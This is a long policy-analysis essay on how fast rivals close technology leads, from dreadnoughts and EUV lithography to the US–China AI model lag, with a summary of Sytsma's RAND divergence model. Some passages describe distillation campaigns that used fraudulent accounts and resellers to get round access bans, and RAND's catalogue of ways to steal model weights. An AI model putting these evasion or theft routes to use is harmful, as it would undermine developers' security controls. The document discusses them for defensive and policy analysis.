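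The British battleship Dreadnought, which entered service in 1906, made every existing battleship obsolete, including those in Britain's much larger fleet. Germany matched the design within three to five years, even though it had ignored early intelligence about the ship and held back research on the turbines it used. Germany already had excellent steel from Krupp and a strong chemical industry to supply propellant for the guns. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets were about equally accurate, with 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hitting their targets. Britain's remaining advantage was in numbers, with 28 dreadnought battleships at the battle against Germany's 16.

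China had far more help than Germany. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, its hackers broke into Pentagon servers and gained access to about 50 terabytes of data, including designs for American stealth fighters. It also obtained the wreck of an F-117 stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia, and it spent about $22 billion developing fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. The J-20 fighter, which China commissioned in 2017, still had underpowered engines and several features that made it easier to detect than the F-22.

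Gilli and Gilli give two reasons. The first is *absorptive capacity*, meaning the laboratories, factories and trained people a country needs before it can use what it learns from abroad. The Soviet Union, for example, found out from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but its machine tools weren't precise enough to make them. (It later bought suitable tools from a Japanese company and a Norwegian one, in breach of Western export controls.)

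The other reason is that much of the necessary knowledge is *tacit*, meaning that people acquire it through practice and can't fully write it down. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a defector could take only a small part of what the organisation knew. Even the innovator can lose this knowledge. The United States needed about ten years and more than $90 million to resume making a material for its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the people who made the material in the 1980s had left.

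This explains a good deal, but the comparison partly reflects who was copying. Germany was one of the world's leading industrial countries in 1906, while China's aircraft industry in the 1990s was still building on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. China has since been catching up faster. Cliff (2021) points out in *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* that China's J-10 entered service 27 years after the comparable American F-16, but the J-20 came only 12 years after the F-22. These dates don't show whether the Chinese aircraft were as good, which is what Gilli and Gilli ask. Cliff and Gilli and Gilli can both be right if China now produces its versions sooner but they are still somewhat worse. A somewhat worse fighter may be good enough, especially if the follower can build more of them, and China has now built more J-20s than the United States ever built F-22s.

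### One company's hold on lithography

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the circuits of the most advanced chips, has been even harder to copy. Only the Dutch company ASML makes commercial EUV machines. Each one fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second to create a plasma that emits EUV light, which it focuses with mirrors that take months to make, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with EUV didn't appear until 2019. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that a machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers.

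ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, and Western export controls now forbid it, so China has tried to build its own. Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025, partly with components from older ASML machines. The prototype was much larger than ASML's machines. It produced EUV light but no working chips, largely because the team couldn't get mirrors as good as those ASML buys from the German company Zeiss. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the prototype still hadn't made any working chips in August 2026.

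In October 2026 the Shanghai company Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reported that the source produced 15 watts and was three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines use sources of several hundred watts, and a machine with a weaker source prints fewer chips an hour. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable machine within a decade. One suggested that China was publicising its prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export restrictions were pointless.

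Other forecasts are similar. Analysts at the bank UBS put China at about the stage ASML had reached in 2004 and expect no viable alternative within a decade, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. Low and colleagues' starting estimate for large-scale commercial use is the late 2030s. They base this on ASML's timeline alone, and China could be faster because it can learn from ASML's choices. But ASML needed many years of work with chipmakers after its prototypes could produce light, so a few working chips in 2030 wouldn't mean China had caught up.

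China is closer with the previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet lithography. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported in July that China has started mass-producing these machines. Output is still small. James puts it at five machines a year, against 130 for ASML. UBS expects high-volume production in two to five years, while Low and colleagues take the mid-2030s as their starting point for machines that can make fairly advanced chips at commercial scale.

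ASML's monopoly on EUV lithography machines has lasted seven years in commercial use and could plausibly last almost twenty. It has not made the Netherlands a dominant power. ASML depends on German mirrors and American light-source technology, and the United States pressed the Dutch government to block EUV sales to China. Because the suppliers are spread across several countries, the machine is very hard to copy, but no single state fully controls it.

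### Which of these cases AI resembles

| Technology | Leader | First rival | Lag | What held the rival back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-powered cotton spinning | 1771 | 1784 | 13 years | Finding people who could run the machines |
| Dreadnought battleship | 1906 | 1909 | 3 years | A late start |
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 4 years | Uranium and plutonium production |
| F-22-type stealth fighter | 2005 | 2017 | 12 years, for a weaker aircraft | Engines and engineering experience |
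| EUV lithography | 2019 | None yet | 7 years so far | Mirrors and thousands of specialised suppliers |

Ideas spread faster than skills or supply chains. Skills spread when the people who have them move, which is easy when one person, such as Samuel Slater, knows enough to build a mill, and much harder when thousands of engineers each know a small part. A supply chain can't be moved this way, so a rival has to buy from it or build another.

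The atomic bomb is an awkward case, because it needed a huge new industry and the Soviet Union still built its own bomb in four years. Soviet leaders cared little about the cost, and a few working bombs were enough to end the American monopoly. A lithography machine, by contrast, has to run reliably for years at a price chipmakers can afford. A government that wanted AI for military purposes might act more like the Soviet Union than like a chipmaker, and accept wasteful data centres full of inferior chips if they produced the systems it needed.

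AI combines all three kinds of advantage. Its computing power depends on a supply chain that includes ASML's machines. Training the next model depends partly on tacit knowledge, such as researchers' memory of which experiments failed and why. But AI developers write much of what they know into software, which a thief can copy exactly, and the key teams are much smaller than the F-35's.

The comparison with fighters fails for a finished model, because a thief with enough chips can run a stolen model immediately. China's hackers stole drawings, and China still had to build the aircraft. If the model can do engineering or research, the thief also gets some of the know-how that Gilli and Gilli expected to stay inside organisations. Their 2019 claim that AI could complement human creativity and intuition but not replace them is much less safe to assume now.

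The value of a lead also depends heavily on how much the leader can do while it lasts. Three years into its nuclear monopoly, the United States had only about 50 bombs. A leader whose AI sped up weapons production could do far more in the same time. None of these earlier technologies sped up its owner's other work nearly as much as AI might, so their history is a better guide to how long a lead in AI might last than to what a state could do with it.

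## How quickly rivals obtain AI techniques

Rivals have matched new AI models within months, far sooner than countries matched their rivals' stealth fighters or atomic bombs. The lag is also easier to measure, because companies release models on known dates and researchers can run the same tests on a follower's new model and the leader's older ones to see which it matches. By most estimates, the best Chinese models of 2026 were four to eight months behind the best American ones.

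Most leading Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The leading American models are *closed*, so customers use them over the internet without receiving the parameters. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones therefore roughly measure how far China trails the United States.

### The lag in 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions and tasks) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two governments run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), evaluated V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, has a newer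 estimate for the same skills.

| Estimate by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | 8 months |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models at hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
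| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models at hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

American companies have nevertheless stayed ahead for more than three years. According to Epoch AI, they have developed every model at the frontier of its index since 2023. Chinese companies matched each of those models within about a year, but by then American companies had released a newer one.

In the formula for the prize, the erosion rate d therefore depends on where the value comes from. It is high if the value comes from a particular capability that others lack, such as the ability to do a certain kind of engineering. It could be much lower if the value comes from always having the better model, as it might in cyber defence.

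### Why the estimates differ

Epoch calculated its four-month figure by comparing models for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations.

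That rule favors followers when the comparison is uncertain. If the open-weight model must score higher outright, the lag is six months. The lag can also be estimated from the difference in scores, which averaged 8 points. Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, so an 8-point gap equals almost seven months of progress. The same data can therefore support a lag of four, six or seven months.

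CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results, with equal weight given to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 99% of the time, the formula predicts that V4 Pro would solve it 88% of the time, which looks like a small gap. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed only about 7% of the time.

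Easy tests and public tests both make followers look closer to the leader than they are. Developers can tune their models to a public benchmark, or the answers can end up in the training data. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5. On a software engineering test that CAISI had kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was roughly level with models two months old, but DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones.

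Press reports sometimes rely on a single flattering result. In July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its rank in tests of web design and similar coding. A week later, the two government institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, the best American models ran their own code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, in about 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The following month, another Chinese company, Zhipu, said its GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according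 to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Epoch later estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

However, AISI thinks it slightly underrated open-weight models because it didn't look for the settings and tools that would get the most out of them. A government that wanted to use such a model for hacking would presumably look for them. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, also completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in April. The best American models completed it in six or seven of ten attempts, but one in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

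A developer can also match an older model while remaining well behind the newest one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 equalled a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, with both scoring 51 on an index made by the firm Artificial Analysis. The best closed model at the time scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures the age of the model that GLM-5.2 matched, not how long Zhipu would need to get from 51 to 60.

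### How close the American companies are to each other

American companies are closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals. The scores below come from data Epoch AI published in late May 2026, and the last column converts them to months at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Company | Best model | Score | Range of uncertainty | Months behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 | – |
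| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 | 6.6 |

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the American companies is uncertain, and that order has since changed. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on its release on 9 November, five points above OpenAI's previous best. Eight days after the release, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that a new OpenAI model had roughly tied it.

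A lead this short is worth little to a company unless the company can keep renewing it. The short lead also limits what a company can achieve by withholding a model, because a competitor may soon sell something similar. A government that wanted to keep American techniques from China would have to restrain several companies at once.

The frontier rose from 159.4 to 174 in under seven months, or about 27 points a year. This rate is based on only two models, but if it continued, a gap of 8 points would equal a lead of less than four months instead of almost seven. As with Kokotajlo's cars on the ramp, the distance between two developers and the time between them can change in different directions.

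### Published research and new products

The easiest way to obtain a technique is to read about it. DeepSeek published the design of its V3 model in December 2024. Moonshot used a very similar design for Kimi K2, released the following July, and openly acknowledged the source. American companies can read the same papers, so publication by a follower helps the leader too. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the analyst Brendan Burke credits Chinese laboratories with cutting the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model determines which parts of a text are relevant to each other, about tenfold. Burke thinks they found the method because they were short of chips.

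The leading companies publish much less than they used to. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its design and the mix of data it learned from. The 2023 report on GPT-4 gave none of these and cited competition as one of the reasons.

DeepSeek reproduced OpenAI's o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering, even though OpenAI kept its methods secret. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released a preview of its own model, R1, that November and the full version on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's preview. DeepSeek trained R1 by giving it problems with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and rewarding it for getting them right.

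As Davidson pointed out, OpenAI had helped DeepSeek by showing that longer reasoning kept improving the results. DeepSeek knew the approach worked and could use its limited computing power to find out how. It could also skip many of the failed experiments that OpenAI had run as the first mover. In *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?* (January 2025), Ege Erdil found that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

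DeepSeek then published its method along with the model, and developers everywhere could use both.

### Distillation

A follower can also train its model on the leader's answers, which is called *distillation*. The follower sends the leader's model many questions, collects the replies and adjusts its own model until it gives similar ones. It can also use the leader's model to grade its own model's attempts, and reward those that score well. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service.

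Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese companies of doing so on a large scale. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, tool use and computer vision |
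| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and replies that would pass Chinese censorship |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' questions with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic could ban an account, but another would replace it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

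Even the smaller numbers of exchanges could help a rival train a model. DeepSeek reported in its R1 paper that it used about 800,000 selected examples of R1's output to train much smaller models, one of which beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about 16 times as many. DeepSeek's 150,000 are fewer, but they could still have been useful for teaching a model particular skills.

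Other evidence supports the general accusation. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get round its access restrictions and collect its models' outputs. Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, between April and June 2026, to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, reports that figure but warns that nobody outside Anthropic has verified the counts.

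In April, the White House science adviser accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" copying in a memo described by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, as TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reported. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

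The agencies' list of American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled is weak evidence about how DeepSeek first caught up. They say it distilled a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek may have used these two models for later updates, but it could not have used them for the version of R1 that startled the industry in January 2025.

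The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had at most 37 days to collect the data and train on it. The US government blocked foreign access to Fable 5 for much of that time. If the agencies are right, the ban either came too late or was too easy to evade.

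It is hard to say how much of China's progress depends on distillation. Anthropic says a significant part does, but it also supports export controls on chips, and it argues that if distillation is overlooked, the progress looks like evidence that the controls don't work. The analysts Osmonbekov interviewed give more credit to efficient engineering. SCSP, which favours a tougher response, accepts that benchmark scores can't separate the effects of distillation from those of engineering. A successful crackdown on distillation would provide some evidence, since the lag should grow if progress depends on it. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months, only a month more than CAISI had measured in April, and named the crackdown as one of several pressures on Chinese laboratories.

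Measures to stop distillation also have drawbacks for the leader. The three agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspicious users, but a company that wrongly suspects a paying customer will give that customer worse answers. Stricter identity checks also put off customers. A state that withheld its best model would prevent distillation, because rivals can't distil a model they can't query, but it would give up the sales.

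### Staff and theft

Researchers who change employers take their know-how with them. Several people who had worked on GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and its models now perform about as well as OpenAI's. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

In 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed, Meta tried to catch up with the leading AI companies by hiring researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored within three points of the best model on Epoch's index at the time. Meta was also spending heavily on data centres, so the hiring doesn't fully explain this result. Researchers also move between countries. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, became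 chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent in December 2025.

Some employees take documents as well as what they remember. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. He started copying in May 2022, and Google didn't discover it until late 2023. The documents would have helped a rival build a large computing system, but the rival would still have needed the chips, which China doesn't have enough of.

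A stolen model is useful to a rival much sooner than a copied technique, and models can spread easily. In February 2023 Meta gave its original LLaMA model to selected researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it on a public forum for anyone to download. But Meta was sharing LLaMA fairly widely, and companies guard their most valuable files much more closely.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), identifies 38 ways to steal a trained model's weights (the numbers in its file), including bribing staff, exploiting software flaws and tampering with hardware before delivery. It defines five levels of security, from one that stops amateurs to one that stops most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The report concludes that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach the highest level.

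Because model files are large, an owner can make a model harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves its network. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes about 22 hours to copy over a connection of 100 megabits a second. At one megabit a second, it takes about three months, which gives the owner far more time to notice. The limit wouldn't stop somebody from carrying a disk out of the building, so the owner has to restrict physical access too.

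A rival that stole a finished model could cut its lag from months to almost nothing in a day. The benchmark history contains no obvious case of this, but a thief that wanted to keep its access might never release the model. An average lag of seven months is therefore weak evidence of how secure a future lead would be.

### Independent discovery

Even perfect security can't stop a rival from having the same idea. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a way to send secret messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept it classified until 1997, but three researchers at MIT found essentially the same method in 1977 and published it. It became known as RSA, after their initials.

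Something similar may have happened at the AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 5 December 2026). Both had been testing unreleased models. They told the US government before the public and are withholding the methods and the names of the algorithms. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, The Record, December 2026).

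Without the names, outsiders can't tell whether both companies found the same weakness. But two competitors evidently reached this kind of result at about the same time, without either having to steal it from the other. If discoveries follow more or less automatically once a model is good enough, a company can keep one to itself only while its models are ahead. The lead between Anthropic and OpenAI is currently weeks or months.

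The two companies aren't fully independent, since they hire from the same small group of people, read the same papers and use similar methods. A Chinese laboratory with older models and fewer chips might need much longer. On the other hand, cryptographers everywhere learned from the announcement that there was something to find, much as DeepSeek learned from o1 that long reasoning would improve results.

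### What the companies keep to themselves

All the published estimates of the lag compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that they may understate the gap, because the leading companies don't always release their best models. The models behind the cryptographic findings, for example, had no public score that a follower could try to match.

The real lag between a leader and a follower is the lag between their releases, plus the time the leader used its model internally before release, minus the time the follower did the same. If the releases are seven months apart, and the leader used its model internally for four months and the follower for one, the real lag is ten months. Four months is a reasonable assumption, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Chinese companies may also hold models back, and if they do so for longer than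 the leader, the lag between releases overstates the real one.

In an extreme case, the leader might stop releasing models. Followers would then catch up with its last public model, and the gap on published benchmarks would shrink to zero even as the real gap kept growing. A foreign government that relied on those benchmarks could wrongly conclude that it had caught up.

Anthropic took a step in this direction in April, when it restricted the release of Mythos, citing the model's hacking ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its advantage in finding them was less clear. But the restriction preserved less of a lead than those seven months suggest. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 in April, and AISI counted both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it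 had observed. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class as Mythos for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Companies have also become more careful about revealing how fast they are improving. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Anthropic evidently believes that its way of using AI in research is worth protecting and that others could copy it from a description.

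### When AI does the research

The measurements since 2023 cover a period when people did most of the research at every company. CFR suggests the gap may already be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models. The usual way of measuring a lag would be slow to show this.

Suppose a follower is seven months behind when the leader's pace of research suddenly doubles, as METR estimates Anthropic's has. The table shows the gap a year later, in months of progress at the old pace, depending on how much the follower speeds up.

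| Follower's new pace | Measured lag | Distance at the old pace | Time for the follower to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9.5 months | 19 months | 19 months |
| 1.5 times as fast | 6.5 months | 13 months | 8.7 months |
| Twice as fast | 3.5 months | 7 months | 3.5 months |

If the follower's pace doesn't change, the distance almost triples, but the measured lag grows by only two and a half months. Epoch and CAISI already disagree by at least that much. If the follower becomes one and a half times as fast, the distance nearly doubles, but the measured lag falls slightly. A stable lag therefore wouldn't show that rivals were still keeping up, although lags of seven months are good evidence that they have obtained techniques quickly so far.

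How much a follower speeds up would depend partly on whether it can still learn from the leader in the ways it does now. If it can buy or distil the leader's latest models, it can use them for its own research. If the leader keeps those models private and, as Kokotajlo expects, AI systems replace the human researchers whom spies could recruit, the follower would have to rely on its own discoveries and its own AI. Good open-weight models would still give it some help, since they can do research too.

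## Whether computing power and reinvestment preserve a lead

A follower that has obtained a technique still needs chips to use it. Training a model takes thousands of them, and running it for a whole economy takes far more. A leader can keep its chips to itself and spend its earnings on more. If it adds chips faster than the follower does, its economic lead might last even though its techniques leak. Sytsma's February 2026 RAND report uses a mathematical model to work out when that would happen.

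### How the gaps feed each other

In the model, there are two blocs, a leader and a follower, and AI can do any work that people can. A bloc's output therefore depends on how good its technology is, how widely it has deployed AI, and how much ordinary capital it has. To deploy AI widely, it also needs hardware, meaning chips, data centres and electricity.

Sytsma tracks the gaps between the blocs: x for technology, z for deployment, h for hardware and y for income. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The gaps change each year as follows:

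change in x = φ + λx × x + β × (z or h, whichever is smaller)

change in z = ξ + λz × z + ρ × x − τ × (any amount by which z exceeds h)

change in h = ψ + λh × h + μ × y

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Whether a technology gap shrinks (negative) or widens by itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
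| λz | How fast a deployment gap shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader improves its technology by deploying AI more widely | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

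The head start fades after 3 to 24 months, and the outcome then depends on the other terms. For example, a λ of −0.14 would halve a gap in about five years if nothing else affected it.

The income gap is y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z), where k is the gap in ordinary capital. If investment responds quickly to higher productivity, k rises to match y, and the income gap is x + z. If investment responds slowly, the income gap takes longer to open. When hardware is scarce, h replaces z, because a bloc can't benefit from AI it lacks the chips to run.

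Suppose that hardware is plentiful and that the technology gap would shrink by itself. The gaps can still widen, provided that

βρ > λxλz

The left side multiplies how much the leader learns from deployment by how much deployment grows as technology improves. The right side is the product of the two decay rates, which is positive because both rates are negative. Sytsma calls the loop between learning and deployment the development flywheel.

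One of Sytsma's example scenarios sets all three λs at −0.15, β at 0.2 and ρ at 0.4. A technology gap of 0.10 then adds 0.04 a year to the deployment gap, enough to sustain a deployment gap of about 0.27. A deployment gap of that size adds about 0.053 a year to the technology gap, while imitation removes only 0.015, so the leader pulls further ahead.

If hardware is short, what matters is how much of its extra income the leader spends on hardware. The gaps widen if

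βμ > λx(λh + μ)

In the same scenario μ is 0.05, so the technology gap of 0.10 sustains a hardware gap of only 0.05. That adds 0.01 a year to the technology gap, less than the 0.015 that imitation removes, so the follower catches up. The leader would pull away if μ were above about 0.064, for example at 0.1.

Sytsma chose the range for μ to represent annual spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3% to 10% of GDP. The lower end is close to recent worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, and the upper end represents a wartime effort. On that scale, the leader in this example would have to spend more than about 6% of its GDP a year to stay ahead. A shortage of chips therefore slows the leader at first, but can later protect its lead if it is rich enough to overcome the shortage by spending more.

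### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The runs cover eight scenarios, which differ in the length of the head start and how quickly investment responds.

| Head start | Runs that converge (fast / slow investment) | Runs that reach a hundredfold income gap within 20 years (fast / slow investment) |
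|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

In about a fifth of the runs, the blocs converge. In 39% to 62%, depending on the scenario, the leader becomes a hundred times as rich as the follower within 20 years, which means growing about 26 percentage points faster each year. In the remaining runs, the gap keeps widening, but after 20 years the leader is on average only about 30% richer than the follower. Many of the divergent runs would therefore look like ordinary economic competition to people at the time.

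A longer head start hardly changes the share of runs that converge. It mostly makes runs that would have diverged anyway reach a hundredfold gap sooner.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λx, meaning that the leader's better AI helped it improve its AI faster than imitators could catch up. Reinvestment in hardware caused the gap in another 80 runs. The development flywheel caused it in only two, mainly because deployment soon needed more chips than were available. Runs with this self-reinforcing technology took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap, though a few took only three. Runs without it took a median of about 14.5 years, according to Sytsma's own summary of the report.

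Sytsma also tested two responses a follower could make once the leader was five times as rich. One, "full-stack denial", slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware supply. The other, "ecosystem containment", discourages other countries from adopting the leader's AI. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap.

| Response | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
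|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 15% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

When strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without it. The last column is based on only about 80 runs. Strong denial worked better when the follower acted earlier. With self-reinforcing technology, it prevented a hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time if the follower started while the income gap was still small.

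It is hard to see how a country with a fifth of the leader's income would carry out full-stack denial unless it controlled something the leader needed. China has some leverage of this kind. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume sales of Nvidia chips to get China to restart shipments of important materials. But the best-known controls on AI hardware are those the leading country has imposed on its followers, and Sytsma didn't test their effect.

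### How much depends on the assumptions

Sytsma drew λx evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the runs assumed that a technology gap widens by itself. By this reference's calculation, that is about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs, and 1,942 of them (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, only 82 (about 5%) reached a gap that large, and more than half converged.

The overall result therefore depends heavily on how likely self-reinforcing technology is, which the model doesn't estimate. A reader who accepted the rest of the model would expect a hundredfold gap about 20% of the time if they put that chance at 20%, and about 42% of the time if they put it at 50%.

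The upper limit of 0.50 is also debatable. Sytsma starts from an estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year, and supposes that automated research would make this four times as fast. Half of software progress then counts towards the quality of a bloc's technology, and a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after imitation. This gives

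0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

The assumption that a quarter of the speed-up remains is a guess. If only a tenth remained, the upper limit would be about 0.2, and technology would be self-reinforcing in about 40% of the runs.

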